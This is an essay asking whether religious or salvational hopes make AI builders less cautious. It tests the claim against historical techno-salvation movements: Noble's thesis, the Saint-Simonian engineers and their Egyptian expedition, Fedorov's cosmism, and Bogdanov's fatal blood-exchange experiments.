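# Religious Motives for Building Superintelligence and Their Precedents in Techno-Salvation Movements

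## The claim and how to test it against history

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual task. The frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the people who lead or finance the field describe its future in religious terms. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told developers in 2024 that working on frontier AI feels like "being on the side of the angels". Labowe-Stoll's *The Deep Spiritual History of AI* presents this remark alongside many others like it. The investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto in 2023 with lines that begin "we believe", like a creed. The philosopher Emile Torres, a critic of this outlook, calls it a "secular religion" that gives atheists the meaning they lack, as the religion scholar Suzanne van Geuns recounts in *Beginning the intelligence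 age* (The Immanent Frame, 2026). The practical worry is that people who expect salvation from a machine may be reckless in building it.

That worry contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence. The first is that some AI builders have a salvational motive, meaning that they want to build the technology because they expect it to bring what religions promise, such as an end to death. An atheist can have this motive as easily as a believer. The second is that motives of the same kind shaped earlier techno-salvation movements, organised groups that looked to technology for immortality, a perfected humanity or union with the divine. The third is that the motive biases AI builders against caution, where caution means a willingness to slow, test, limit or stop a project because of the harm it might do.

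Quotations about God and angels, however many, are evidence of the motive but almost no evidence of the bias. A person could hope for an end to death and still be the most careful engineer in the building, and a movement could fill its songs and ceremonies with talk of salvation and still run its boilers much as a railway company did.

### Noble's thesis and its critics

The historian David Noble made the best-known case for the historical claim in *The Religion of Technology* (1997), which traced a thousand years of Western technology to a Christian hope of recovering humankind's lost divinity. In Genesis, God makes human beings in his own likeness. On the reading that interested Noble, they lost much of that likeness, and the knowledge that went with it, when Adam fell, and could recover some of what they had lost through craft and invention. This is an early form of divinization, the idea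 that human beings can become godlike or make a god, here through technology. Noble wrote in the introduction that he meant the link between technology and religion "literally and historically", not as an analogy. He argued that technology and Christianity developed together and that religious belief still pervades engineering.

Noble's story starts in the ninth century with John Scotus Erigena, a philosopher at the court of Charles the Bald, who treated the mechanical arts as a link between human beings and God. *Visionaries fulfilling the divine plan*, Scialabba's review of the book, traces the idea from Erigena to Hugh of St Victor in the twelfth century, who believed these arts restored humanity's likeness to God. Joachim of Fiore, a monastic reformer and prophet of the same century, taught that his own generation was living in the age of the Holy Spirit and that knowledge would increase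 as the end of the world drew near. His teaching is a case of millenarianism, the belief that a perfected world will soon completely replace the present one, and it made each new invention a sign that the change had begun. Noble then finds the hope of restoration in Francis Bacon, the English statesman and philosopher of the early seventeenth century, who wanted science to recover the knowledge that Adam had shared with God. The book's later chapters extend the theme to atomic weapons, space flight, genetic engineering and AI. The scholar Robert Geraci later studied the religious themes in AI more closely.

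Noble's discussion of bias is brief and sweeping. He wrote that people "demand deliverance" from their machines and show an "utter inability to think and act rationally" about them. He also thought that grand technical schemes so often fail to meet basic needs because their makers were aiming to rise above those needs. He asserted this effect on judgement without measuring it. He knew that technologists also pursue power and profit, but he said their "true inspiration" lay in the quest for salvation, in a passage quoted in The Symbolic World's *Technology and the Return of the Old Gods*. It is hard to see what evidence could refute that claim as he stated it.

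The main objection is that Noble has the order backwards. Michael Barnes, a scholar of religion, points out in his Metanexus review of *The Religion of Technology* that the horse collar, the spread of windmills and new methods of glass-making all came before Joachim. In his view, people wanted better tools for ordinary reasons and then justified them in whatever terms their culture respected. In Christian Europe, an inventor who could not show that the work was godly risked being suspected of worldliness or even magic. Whitney (1993), in *Lynn White, Ecotheology, and History*, reached a similar conclusion about White, the medievalist whose work Noble built on, arguing that religious values more likely justified technical activity that people had taken up for other reasons.

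Noble has a partial answer on dates, because Erigena wrote some three centuries before Joachim. His best answer comes from Lynn White himself, whose *Cultural Climates and Technological Advance in the Middle Ages* (1971) compared Latin Europe with Byzantium and Islam, which had inherited much of the same Greek and Semitic learning and had similar needs. Windmills were in use by the tenth century in parts of eastern Iran and Afghanistan where running water was scarce, but White found no evidence that they spread through the rest of the Islamic world. A different type appeared in Yorkshire in 1185 and spread across Europe. German crusaders had taken it to Syria within seven years, yet in 1206 al-Jazari, the leading Arabic writer on engineering, still dismissed wind-driven mills as nonsense because the wind is too fickle. White concluded that these societies acted differently because they had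 different ideas about what kinds of action were important, and he traced those ideas to religion.

The comparison is a good one, but it doesn't prove as much as Noble needs it to. White himself ranked China with Europe for inventiveness until the mechanical clock arrived in the fourteenth century, and China had no belief in a Fall that technology could reverse. The monks also fit the theory less well than they first seem to. *Christianity and the History of Technology*, a 2012 survey of this literature, reports the historian George Ovitt's finding that Benedictines valued labour as a spiritual discipline and gave it up when they could pass it to lay brothers or hired workers. Even Scialabba, retelling Noble's story, suggests that theologians may have come to value the mechanical arts because the horse collar and the iron plough had already changed daily life. *Lynn White Jr.'s 'The Historical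 Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis'* (Whitney, 2015), written two decades after Whitney's first article, describes a consensus that religion is an important factor in how societies treat nature, though not the only one. The same seems roughly true of religion's influence on technology.

Whether the religious justification came before or after the work began matters less for caution than either side supposes, because even a late justification can make people harder to stop. An engineer may take up rockets for pleasure, come to see the work as God's will ten years later, and from then on dismiss a bad test result. If Barnes is right that any inventor in a religious age would have used religious words, those words are poor evidence of motive, and historians have to look at conduct.

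### Löwith, Blumenberg and an empty place

Philosophers had already argued over a more general version of Noble's thesis. The German philosopher Karl Löwith held that the modern belief in progress is Christian hope without God. "We are still Jews and Christians", he wrote, whatever we call ourselves. *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, a short paper that announced his book *Meaning in History* (1949), contrasts this belief with the outlook of the ancients. Greek historians expected states to grow and decay as living things do. Polybius admired the Roman general Scipio for reflecting, after the fall of Carthage, that Rome would one day meet the same fate. The Hebrew prophets and the Christians saw a single history moving toward a single fulfilment. Voltaire and his successors still expected a fulfilment but no longer relied on providence, and Löwith thought that only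 the older faith could explain why anyone would expect history to have one.

If he was right, people who trust in progress rely on a belief they say they have given up. Hans Blumenberg, another German philosopher, attacked this conclusion at a congress in 1962 and then at length in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1983 in English). He objected that Christians were waiting for an event that would break into history from outside, whereas progress grows out of what people do within it. He added that for most of the Christian era the Last Judgment inspired more fear than hope, and that it discouraged the long constructive effort progress requires. Blumenberg traced the idea of progress instead to the seventeenth century, when scientists stopped deferring to Aristotle and began to think of knowledge as something many people build up over generations by a shared method, and writers and artists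 stopped treating ancient works as models that nobody could equal. In his account, these experiences led to the modest idea that people can know more and do better than their predecessors.

Blumenberg argued that thinkers such as Hegel and Marx turned progress into a law of all history because Christianity had taught Europeans to ask what history as a whole means, from the Creation to the end. When thinkers gave up the Christian answer, they still felt obliged to have one, so they stretched the modest idea of progress to fill the gap. He called this "reoccupation". On his account, people inherit the questions of the previous age and have to find their own answers, which may be inadequate.

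Blumenberg also put the burden of proof on anyone who calls one thing a secularised version of another. They should be able to identify what passed from religion to the secular world, show that it first belonged to religion, and show that someone took it, much as a state takes church land. Writers on AI rarely attempt this. The singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that it changes life in ways no one can forecast, resembles the Second Coming in some respects, but that resemblance is not enough to show that the idea was taken from religion.

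*Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, a February 2024 essay by the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, applies Blumenberg's view to AI. Medieval theologians such as William of Ockham imagined a God of unlimited power whom no human standard could bind, and they distinguished what such a God could do from what he had in fact ordained. Moynihan sees a similar distinction in how researchers now separate an AI that acts in line with human interests from one that might do anything. He also finds precedents for both sides of the argument over how fast to build AI. Gregory of Nyssa warned in the fourth century against reaching perfection too quickly, while the Brethren of the Free Spirit, medieval radicals, rejected moral restraint in order to become divine.

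He thinks both sides are discussing reasonable subjects, superintelligence and human extinction, but that these subjects easily fill the place religion left vacant. One symptom is the expectation that a well-behaved superintelligence would answer every question and bring history to a happy end. He warns that when people think such an end is within reach, the size of the stakes can overwhelm their decisions and lead them to act rashly. That is a plausible mechanism for the bias, though he offers no evidence that it has operated in any lab. His account also complicates a simpler version of the charge, because if those who want to race and those who want to stop have inherited the same scheme, the inheritance cannot by itself explain why one group is less cautious.

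### What a religious origin proves

Rejecting a belief because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. George Boole, the nineteenth-century mathematician whose algebra underlies digital computing, had what he later described as a mystical experience at seventeen, and Labowe-Stoll reports that he expected his discoveries to reveal the mind of God. His algebra also works for people who don't share his beliefs. Similarly, whether AI will cure ageing or kill a great many people depends on biology, computing and what people do, not on whether a forecaster's ideas came from the Book of Revelation. Moynihan makes the same point about danger, arguing that religious echoes in the debate do not show that AI is safe.

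How someone came to a belief affects how far we should trust their testimony. If they would have believed in a coming transformation whatever the evidence, their confidence gives others very little reason to agree. The belief may still be true, but others should judge that by examining the evidence themselves.

Van Geuns makes a related point about judging ideas by their origins. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru have traced the ideas behind AI development to eugenics. Van Geuns replies that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so the association is too widespread to discredit those ideas by itself. Van Geuns describes the phrase "secular religion" as "not a gotcha but a guidepost". It suggests where to look for a bias but doesn't establish that there is one.

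### Bias and values

A builder is biased against caution if they accept more danger, or discount more evidence of danger, than their own aims and information justify. Judging builders by their own aims distinguishes bias from a difference in values.

Suppose a project either succeeds and brings a gain G, or fails, with probability p, and brings a loss L, both measured against leaving the world as it is. Going ahead has a positive expected value when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, or equivalently when p is less than G/(G + L). Someone who thinks the loss is nine times as large as the gain should stop once the chance of failure reaches 10 per cent. Someone who thinks the gain is as large as the loss, because it includes an end to death, can accept any chance of failure up to 50 per cent. Their disagreement is about values, and neither is making a mistake given the values they hold. Other people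 may have a strong moral complaint against the second, who is gambling with lives besides their own.

If the first person sees evidence of a 20 per cent chance of failure but settles on 5 per cent because they cannot bear to give up the project, they are biased. An honest misreading of the same evidence would not be bias, even if it led to the same disaster.

The calculation leaves out the option of waiting, which matters a good deal to people with a salvational motive. If the paradise they hope for would last a million years, a ten-year delay would lose only a hundred-thousandth of it, and even a tiny reduction in the risk of failure would outweigh that loss. A builder who hopes for such a paradise is therefore probably working against their own aims by rushing. But a builder has a real reason to hurry if they want to save people who are dying now, or if they believe a less careful rival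 will otherwise get there first.

### Three questions for the record

Historical records seldom show what probabilities people had in mind, but they do show what people did. Three questions identify the conduct that matters here. *What danger did the group accept?* The answer depends on what members knew at the time and whether a warning ever changed their plans, and it means little without a comparison to people who took similar risks for ordinary reasons. *Whom did the promise of salvation attract?* Such a promise could make an organisation less cautious without changing anyone's mind, by attracting people who already took danger lightly and deterring those who worried about it. *What happened to dissenters?* Leaders learn much of what they know about danger from their own members, who will soon stop raising objections if leaders treat them as a lack of faith.

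The answer to each question could count against the claim. Believers may have paid for extra tests or stopped work, perhaps because they thought they had more to lose. Recruits may have joined for the salary. Dissenters may have won the argument and stayed, or may have fared no better in firms that promised only profit. The strongest evidence against the claim would be a project in which the most fervent members were also the most careful, or one in which recklessness rose and fell with money, rivalry or state pressure while the hope of salvation stayed constant.

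The historical test fails if cases are chosen for their drama. A historian who starts with Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect whose members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, will find hopes of salvation alongside disaster, since the attack is why most people have heard of the sect. Groups that had equally great hopes and hurt nobody are easier to overlook. According to the Kirkus Reviews summary of Noble's book, the physicists Michael Faraday and James Clerk Maxwell shared Isaac Newton's millenarian hopes, yet their work isn't cited as a warning. A fair count would include them, along with both reckless and careful projects whose builders had no such hopes.

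The same problem arises inside a single project. The 2012 survey criticises Noble for listing plausible instances without drawing precise causal links. Barnes asks what proportion of the space programme's engineers and astronauts connected the work with their religion. He asks the same about the geneticists and the people who proposed and paid for their projects, but Noble gives no figure for any of these groups.

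## The Saint-Simonians and their religion of industry

The Saint-Simonians are one early techno-salvation movement for which historians can give the kind of figure that Barnes wanted from Noble. Between 1825 and 1832, these followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French nobleman and social theorist, built a church on his ideas about industrial society. They recruited hard among the state's engineers and kept the replies, so historians can count the engineers who joined and trace the departures of most of them.

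### From a theory to a church

Saint-Simon liked large public works from an early age. According to the Catholic Encyclopedia's *Saint-Simon and Saint-Simonism*, he was 23 and had just served in the American War of Independence when he offered the viceroy of Mexico a plan for a canal between the Atlantic and Pacific. He grew rich by speculation during the French Revolution, had lost everything by 1805, and spent much of the rest of his life writing about how to organise society after the fall of the old order.

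Saint-Simon wanted to put productive people in charge. *The Proffered Pen* (Brick, 2011) explains that artists would set society's aims, scientists would work out how to reach them, and manufacturers and labourers would carry out the work. Nobles, officials, soldiers and lawyers would have no place. Saint-Simon thought people wasted energy dominating one another and hoped they would learn to dominate nature together instead. In his last book, *The New Christianity*, he called for a religious revival that would inspire everyone to work for the good of the poor.

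Saint-Simon died in 1825 and hardly anyone noticed. Prosper Enfantin and Saint-Amand Bazard gradually took over his small circle of disciples. Enfantin had studied at the École Polytechnique, the Paris school that trained engineers and technical officers for the state, until his family could no longer afford it. Bazard had belonged to the Carbonari, a secret revolutionary society. The group began with an economic journal, then gave lectures that went well beyond Saint-Simon's ideas. They wanted to abolish inheritance and make a central bank the sole heir to all productive property, so that the people running mines and factories would be chosen for ability rather than birth. By 1829 Enfantin and Bazard were the two "supreme fathers" of a church, which soon had preachers, missions abroad and a newspaper, *Le Globe*.

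Members hoped for a salvation on earth for everyone, with war and poverty ended and humanity united in one "universal association". They expected engineers and bankers to bring it about. Michel Chevalier, the mining engineer who edited *Le Globe*, planned a system of railways and waterways that would join Europe to the East around the Mediterranean, and he called the railway the most perfect material symbol of universal association. French engineers had believed since the eighteenth century that good roads civilised people, and the Saint-Simonians extended this belief to the whole planet, with canals at Suez and Panama. A few went much further, including Charles Lambert, another mining engineer, who predicted in 1833 that the equator would slowly align with the plane of the earth's orbit and give a regenerated world perpetual spring.

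### Who joined, and why

In *Industrie et régénération sociale*, Antoine Picon counted about 60 graduates of the École Polytechnique who were committed to the movement. He required that they had done something to spread the doctrine or put it into practice, such as giving up a career for it or recommending the newspaper *Le Globe* to colleagues. In the movement's correspondence he found just over 70 sympathisers, most of whom had written to the newspaper in the early 1830s. The school had some 3,500 graduates around 1830, so about 1.7 per cent were committed, or 3.7 per cent with the sympathisers included. The true audience was probably larger, because not every reader wrote in, but it fell well short of the hundreds of engineers that the economist Friedrich Hayek later described.

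The rate was much higher in the Mines corps, a small and prestigious body of state mining engineers. Just over 10 of its 70 or so active members were committed, or about 15 per cent, roughly nine times the rate among all graduates. The roads and bridges corps, the Ponts et Chaussées, supplied nearly twice as many converts, but from a staff of 546, so its rate was below 4 per cent.

Gallice (1994), in *Les ingénieurs saint-simoniens*, gives higher figures of nearly 16 out of 60 to 70 mining engineers and about 30 out of some 280 roads and bridges engineers. Half of the 50 or so state engineers he counted did little more than read *Le Globe* and pass on its economic ideas. The two historians disagree on the size of the roads corps and the number of converts, but by both counts the mining engineers joined at more than twice the rate of the roads and bridges engineers.

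This success came partly from deliberate recruiting at the school. Enfantin said the school must be the channel through which their ideas spread into society, and Chevalier hoped that engineers would help to form a political party of the workers. The leaders lectured to the students and sent *Le Globe* free to engineers and technical officers. They also gained members through friendships. Abel Transon, a mining engineer and early member, gradually converted Chevalier, Lambert and Henri Fournel, who had all studied at the École des Mines. The corps had only 70 people, so one circle of friends could make the percentage who joined strikingly high.

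Picon gives several reasons why the message appealed to engineers. Graduates of the 1820s often had dull provincial posts and slow promotion, in a country where landed property counted for more than examination results. The Mines corps sent Jean Reynaud, one of its most brilliant young engineers, to Corsica, where there was nothing to mine. He complained that his duties were "completely illusory" and joined the movement soon afterwards. Such frustration made engineers receptive, but Picon thinks the doctrine attracted them mainly because it gave them the role of organising a new society. Years of examinations and grades had also given many of them a liking for rank. Lambert stayed loyal to Enfantin even when Enfantin's moral teaching shocked him, and explained that he had never been able to work at anything without a hierarchy.

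Most of the engineers took up the economics and left the religion alone. Bardin wrote that he feared the word "religion" as much as a man with rabies fears water. Baudin called himself a Saint-Simonian without the faith. Picon warns against dismissing the religious side, because many letters to *Le Globe* are strikingly devout in tone, even allowing for rhetoric. One young artilleryman told Enfantin he had faith that they would convert the world. Gallice adds that engineers who expected industry to abolish evil found it natural that a new religion should come with it. So some of the 60 had a salvational motive, but it would be a mistake to attribute one to all of them.

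The movement's poor record with artists suggests that self-interest mattered a good deal. Saint-Simon had given artists the noblest task in his system, and his followers appealed to them directly, but few joined and even fewer stayed. *De la théorie à la pratique*, a chapter on the movement's art, explains that the doctrine offered engineers and administrators tangible gains in power and status. Artists had to accept a far more ambitious metaphysics in return for a vague promise about the future, and those who did were mostly people whose careers were going badly. If the hope of salvation had been the main attraction, artists would probably have responded at least as warmly as mining engineers.

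There is also little sign that the movement selected people who took danger lightly. The engineers were mostly between 25 and 30, ambitious and bored. That may have made them bolder than their superiors, hardly any of whom joined, but the same would have been true of recruits to any new venture.

### The break with Bazard and the way out

The movement's worst quarrel began in the summer of 1831, when Enfantin started to teach a new morality of sex and marriage, which outsiders and some members took for a defence of free love. Bazard could not accept it, and after months of argument and several failed compromises he left in November. Many of the leading members, including Reynaud, left too.

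Enfantin, now the sole leader, pushed the movement further towards religion in early 1832. The practical engineers were already restless. Charles Didion, of the roads corps, had complained the previous October that the leaders had two newspapers for the future and none for the present. Étienne Capella, who had run missions in the provinces, protested that they were dreaming instead of working. Enfantin answered that he was no longer much interested in converting engineers or building a railway, and thought only of making the movement loved and admired. Gallice finds that most of the engineers drifted away around this time.

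In April 1832 Enfantin withdrew with about forty men to his house at Ménilmontant, then just outside Paris. They dismissed the servants, gave up sex, and wore waistcoats that buttoned at the back so that each man needed another's help to dress. They were waiting for a female messiah who would complete the new morality. On some Sundays as many as 10,000 Parisians came to watch them eat and sing.

During an armed uprising in Paris that June, Enfantin ordered a local organiser named Caboche to represent the "peaceful family" in the faubourg Saint-Antoine, a working-class district caught up in the revolt. When Caboche hesitated, Enfantin dismissed him and gave his post to Hoart, a former army captain. This is only one case, and the danger was political rather than technical, but it shows that Enfantin could punish caution.

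The government put the leaders on trial in August for offending public morals and breaking the law on associations. Thirty-five of their witnesses refused to take the oath without Enfantin's permission. The court sentenced Enfantin, Chevalier and the writer Charles Duveyrier to a year in prison and dissolved the society. In October, a second court acquitted the leaders of fraud after donors, some of whom had already broken with Enfantin, testified that they had given their money freely.

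Members could leave without much trouble. In November 1832 Gustave d'Eichthal, one of Enfantin's closest companions, told him that everyone would gradually abandon him. D'Eichthal put on ordinary clothes, had his beard trimmed and made peace with his parents, and Enfantin approved. Chevalier broke away the following year. By about 1835 nearly all the École Polytechnique graduates in the movement had left. As reasons for the departures, Picon lists pressure from families and employers, weariness with the leaders' quarrels, and disappointment that the movement had done so little for the poor.

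Alexis Legrand, the head of the Ponts et Chaussées, wrote in 1834 that his administration had re-employed several Saint-Simonian engineers and had no reason to regret it. A few lost some pay. Chevalier got a mission to study railways in the United States and later advised Napoleon III on economic policy, while Didion and Paulin Talabot, another roads engineer, became directors of railway companies. Members who had resigned their posts to preach fared worse, at least financially.

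Having a profession to return to probably made it easier for engineers to say no to Enfantin. Their departure left him with the followers least likely to contradict him.

According to Gallice, nearly two-thirds of the Saint-Simonian engineers later helped plan or develop a railway. Comparing the safety record of their lines with that of other companies would directly test whether the old faith had made them less cautious. Neither Gallice nor Picon makes that comparison, so the best evidence about danger comes from the few who followed Enfantin to Egypt.

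### The Nile dam and the plague

In prison Enfantin came to believe that the woman messiah was in the East, and that a canal through Suez should be the movement's great work. *Bidoun*'s "Free Love, Funny Costumes and a Canal at Suez" quotes his announcement that Suez was "the center of our life of labor". The preacher Émile Barrault had already gone to Constantinople to find her and predicted that she would appear there in May 1833. The Ottoman authorities expelled his party within days. *Les saint-simoniens en Égypte* (Levallois, 2014) recounts that thirteen Saint-Simonians reached Alexandria that May, and that Enfantin joined them in October.

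About eighty members went to Egypt. The purpose of the journey was a vast engineering project, but by Gallice's count only four of them were engineers from the Mines or the Ponts et Chaussées. Chevalier and the other engineers thought the scheme too mad and stayed at home, and most of the engineers had already stopped believing in Enfantin.

Mehmet Ali, the ruler of Egypt, had the power to decide what to build. In January 1834 Fournel, the expedition's leading engineer, argued for the canal before Mehmet Ali's council for three days, but the council preferred a dam at the point where the Nile divides, to improve irrigation in the delta. Fournel lost heart and went home. He told Enfantin that he had come to do real work and had been given none. He also missed his small daughter.

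Enfantin wrote to Fournel that he could regard the dam as an ordinary industrial job, only distantly connected to the renewal of humanity. He told his other followers that no nation could undertake a greater peaceful project, and that Fournel's departure was a reason to love their leader more. He also sent two disciples to Paris to limit the damage if Fournel talked. He seems to have treated the loss of his best engineer mainly as a threat to morale.

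Work on the dam began with great ceremony on 15 August 1834. The plan required tens of thousands of labourers, and Enfantin dreamed of an industrial army marching to music with picks on their shoulders. He had no formal authority over the site. Its director, Louis Linant, was a French engineer in Egyptian service and a friend of the Saint-Simonians, but not a member. Progress was slow, and in 1835 plague broke out. Levallois writes that the epidemic and a worsening shortage of money changed Mehmet Ali's mind, and he declared that he wanted no more dams. Another engineer resumed the project in 1847.

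As the plague spread, Enfantin travelled to Upper Egypt and left Hoart and another former captain, Bruneau, at the dam. He seems to have left more from weariness than fear, since he wrote that he meant to amuse himself and see the country. When he heard that Mehmet Ali had postponed the dam indefinitely, he told a disciple that this was no more a defeat than the closure of their newspapers had been.

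Brick says only that several members died on the dam project. A list Enfantin drew up in 1845 includes 55 men who took part in the expedition, some of them friends of the movement rather than members. Twelve of the 55 died in Egypt, and two more in Sennar, in what is now Sudan. Enfantin attributed eight of the deaths to plague, though the number of plague deaths is sometimes given as twelve. The eight included two doctors in Cairo, and a blacksmith and a mechanic at the dam. Hoart also died at the dam, in October 1835, but the list doesn't give the cause.

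Twelve deaths among 55 men is a death rate of 22 per cent. With Gallice's figure of eighty members, it would be about 15 per cent, though the two groups don't match exactly. Either rate is terrible for an expedition of mostly young people. Enfantin recorded only his own circle, so his list doesn't show how many Egyptian labourers died.

It is much harder to show that faith made these deaths more likely. Plague killed people in Egypt whatever they believed, so the party's death rate should be compared with that of other Europeans who worked there for a salary in the same years. Most of the party had also arrived before the epidemic began, so they had not sailed despite a warning of it.

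Devotion kept some of the Saint-Simonians in Egypt. A follower named Ollivier refused Enfantin's advice to strike out on his own because he could not bear to leave him. Ollivier died on a farm near Alexandria in 1836. Others stayed because they had found good jobs. Lambert spent about twenty years in Egypt and ran its polytechnic school, and Bruneau directed an artillery school until 1846. Egypt's ruler decided both to start the dam and to abandon it. He wanted irrigation, was short of money, and did not share the Saint-Simonians' hopes.

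### What they contributed to Suez

Enfantin was back in France by January 1837 and kept working to get the canal built. In the 1840s he founded a company to study the project. It paid for new measurements of land levels across the isthmus, which Linant used to draw a new map in 1847. Talabot, who by then worked in railways, designed an indirect route. The company never got permission to dig.

Ferdinand de Lesseps, a French diplomat who had known the Saint-Simonians when he was a vice-consul in Egypt, persuaded the country's new ruler, Said, in the 1850s to let him build a canal by the direct route. Bidoun reports that Lesseps used the Saint-Simonians' calculations and never publicly acknowledged that he had relied on them.

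The Saint-Simonians spent years publicising the Suez Canal and supplied some of the technical groundwork, but they did not hold the concession, choose the final route or manage the labourers. The dangers the labourers faced are therefore evidence about Lesseps's company and the Egyptian state, not about the Saint-Simonians. Enfantin died five years before the canal opened in November 1869, and no Saint-Simonians were invited to the opening.

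## Russian God-builders and cosmists

While the Saint-Simonians wanted to end war and poverty, Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian who died in 1903, wanted science to resurrect everyone who had ever died. A few years later, some Russian Marxists, known as the God-builders, proposed a socialist religion with humanity as its object of worship. Later writers often group both under "Russian cosmism", but Fedorov and the God-builders had different aims and mostly different followers. The God-builders came much closer to political power, so most of the evidence about danger concerns them.

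### Fedorov's common task

Fedorov was an Orthodox Christian who saw Christianity as above all a religion of resurrection. He thought people had a duty to imitate Christ by using science and technology to raise the dead. According to the historian Asif Siddiqi's *Tsiolkovskii and the Invention of 'Russian Cosmism'* (2016), Fedorov called this duty the "common task" and believed that nobody could cure society's ills without first dealing with death. He hoped for a world in which births and deaths would end and earlier generations would gradually return to life.

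Fedorov thought resurrecting the dead would require people to find the particles of their bodies and put them together again. Some particles had scattered through the universe, so people would have to travel to the Moon, the planets and the stars to recover them. The resurrected would then settle in space, because the Earth could not feed or house them all. As first steps, Fedorov proposed controlling the weather and steering the Earth like a ship.

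Fedorov's scheme required every human being to take part, and Siddiqi thinks it can be read as totalitarian for that reason. But Fedorov had no means of compelling anyone. He published nothing in his lifetime, and his disciples printed only 480 copies of the first volume of his work and gave them away. Tolstoy and Dostoyevsky admired some of his ideas, and a small circle of followers kept them alive in the 1920s. The Biocosmists, a separate group of artists whose journals contained mostly poems, announced after Lenin's death in 1924 that they would resurrect him.

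Universal resurrection is about as large a promise as one can imagine, but there is no sign that these people harmed anyone in pursuing it. They also had no laboratory, money or state support, so they never had to choose between pursuing resurrection and keeping someone safe.

### A religion of humanity

The God-builders belonged to the Bolsheviks, the Marxist faction that Lenin and the doctor and philosopher Alexander Bogdanov helped found. *Myth and Authority in Early Soviet Culture* (Williams, 1981), a draft conference paper, describes how some Bolsheviks turned to religion as a strategy after their first revolution failed in 1905. A priest, Father Gapon, had stirred up more workers with icons and robes than Marxist agitators had with arguments.

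Anatoly Lunacharsky, the most explicit of the God-builders, called for a religion that would teach people to sacrifice the "I" to the "we". The collective would outlive its individual members. The novelist Maxim Gorky wrote in 1899 that "Man is everything. He even created God". *Tragic Presentiments* (McConnell, 2024) quotes this line as evidence of a faith in human potential close to a secular religion. In *Confession* (1908), Gorky suggested that socialists needed to build a god of their own. Lunacharsky and Bogdanov stayed with him on Capri that spring.

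This was divinization, though without Fedorov's plan to reassemble the dead. It is less clear that all three men had a salvational motive. Williams regards Lunacharsky and Bogdanov as pragmatists who saw religion as a useful myth for organising workers, which would make God-building partly a recruiting method. Bogdanov, at least, also hoped medicine would conquer death, and he later acted on that hope.

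Lenin attacked both Bogdanov and Lunacharsky in *Materialism and Empiriocriticism* (1909). Bogdanov, following the physicist Ernst Mach, thought that science organises human experience into useful hypotheses and never reaches absolute truth. Lenin thought that Marxism was simply true and that Bogdanov had abandoned materialism. He also thought the tactics Lunacharsky favoured, general strikes and boycotts of parliament, were out of date. Bogdanov was a rival too, second only to Lenin in influence among the Bolsheviks for six years, according to the magazine New Humanist.

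Lenin had Bogdanov expelled in 1909. New Humanist says he lost his place in the party, while EBSCO's *Aleksandr Aleksandrovich Bogdanov* specifies the Bolshevik Center, the faction's leadership. *Alexander A. Bogdanov*, from the National Medical Research Center for Hematology, which he later founded, says only that he left. These accounts are compatible if his removal from the leadership ended his career as a Bolshevik.

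In this quarrel the God-builders, who held the religious hope, were the dissenters, and Lenin, who drove one of them out, despised religion. Williams calls Lenin's own Marxism a quasi-religious faith, and on that view one believer was punishing others. But if any firm political conviction counts as religious, the theory that religious hope makes leaders intolerant fits every purge and so predicts nothing. Lenin's wish to control the faction explains this purge well enough. He also did not silence the God-builders for good. After the revolution, Lunacharsky ran Soviet education, and Bogdanov lectured at Moscow University and helped organise a movement for workers' culture.

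### Bogdanov's blood exchanges

Bogdanov described blood exchanges in *Red Star* (1908), one of his two novels set on Mars, long before he tried them. In a 1922 essay he explained why they might slow ageing or even stop it. He argued that old age affects the whole body, so doctors could not cure it one symptom at a time. If an old person and a young one exchanged blood, the older would gain vigour and the younger would gain immunity the older had built up over a longer life. He expected the young body to overcome any harm from the older blood, and he thought enough exchanges would make the whole human race stronger.

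Bogdanov called this "physiological collectivism". According to Morozova's *"Physiological Collectivism" of Alexander Bogdanov* (2020), he saw it as the highest form of the collectivism on which future society would rest. New Humanist quotes his warning that the path was "full of difficulties and even dangers", including disease transmission.

With three other doctors, he began to experiment on himself and people close to him, first at home and from 1924 at a private hospital. His subjects included his wife, several students and Lenin's sister. In 1925 he proposed an institute for blood transfusion, and in February 1926 the government agreed to create one and made him its director. Morozova concludes that the authorities most likely wanted to keep a disgraced rival as far from politics as possible. The institute also provided them with a useful medical service. It trained doctors, recruited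 donors and prepared the sera needed to test blood groups, and its staff had carried out about 400 transfusions by April 1928.

In March 1928 Bogdanov exchanged blood with Lev Koldomasov, a 21-year-old student who had tuberculosis and malaria. Bogdanov hoped his own immunity would help the student. It was his twelfth transfusion, and within three hours he had a severe reaction, with pains, fever and vomiting. He wrote down his symptoms and, by the institute's account, refused treatment in the interests of science. He died on 7 April.

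Accounts of the cause of Bogdanov's death differ. EBSCO attributes it to a malaria patient's blood, and New Humanist also points to the student's illnesses. Times Higher Education's *A Martian Stranded on Earth*, a review of Nikolai Krementsov's book on Bogdanov, gives the cause as acute haemolysis, the rapid destruction of red blood cells. Haemolysis fits the timing much better, because malaria or tuberculosis caught from the blood would not normally make someone ill within hours. Its trigger is less certain. Earlier transfusions can make the body form antibodies against blood it would once have tolerated, and doctors in 1928 could test only for the main blood groups. If that happened to Bogdanov, the eleven safe transfusions that encouraged him to continue also made the next one more dangerous.

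The authorities investigated but did not report the results, and rumours of suicide or murder spread. Morozova rejects both, citing research by modern physicians, and calls the death an accident that reflected the limits of medicine at the time. Bogdanov lived for about two weeks after the exchange. The student, Koldomasov, recovered fully, became a climatologist and lived until the mid-1980s, according to New Humanist, though some accounts wrongly say that both men died at once.

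Bogdanov took the same kind of risk he asked others to take, and took it twelve times, so he can hardly have cared less about his subjects' safety than about his own. Still, his experiments compare unfavourably with ordinary medicine. James Blundell, the British obstetrician who carried out the first human-to-human transfusion in 1818, wanted to help women who were bleeding to death after childbirth and had little to lose. Bogdanov was not dying, and his only reason to exchange blood was his theory of rejuvenation.

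His hope therefore led him to accept a danger he would otherwise have avoided. It may also have biased him, but that is harder to judge. Someone who expects to lengthen every human life can reasonably risk a lot to find out how. But he chose a partner with two infections after warning about transmitted disease, and as director he probably had no one at the institute who could overrule him. However, doctors with no thought of immortality also experimented on themselves in that period, and his institute still remembers him alongside researchers who died that way.

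### Gorky and the White Sea Canal

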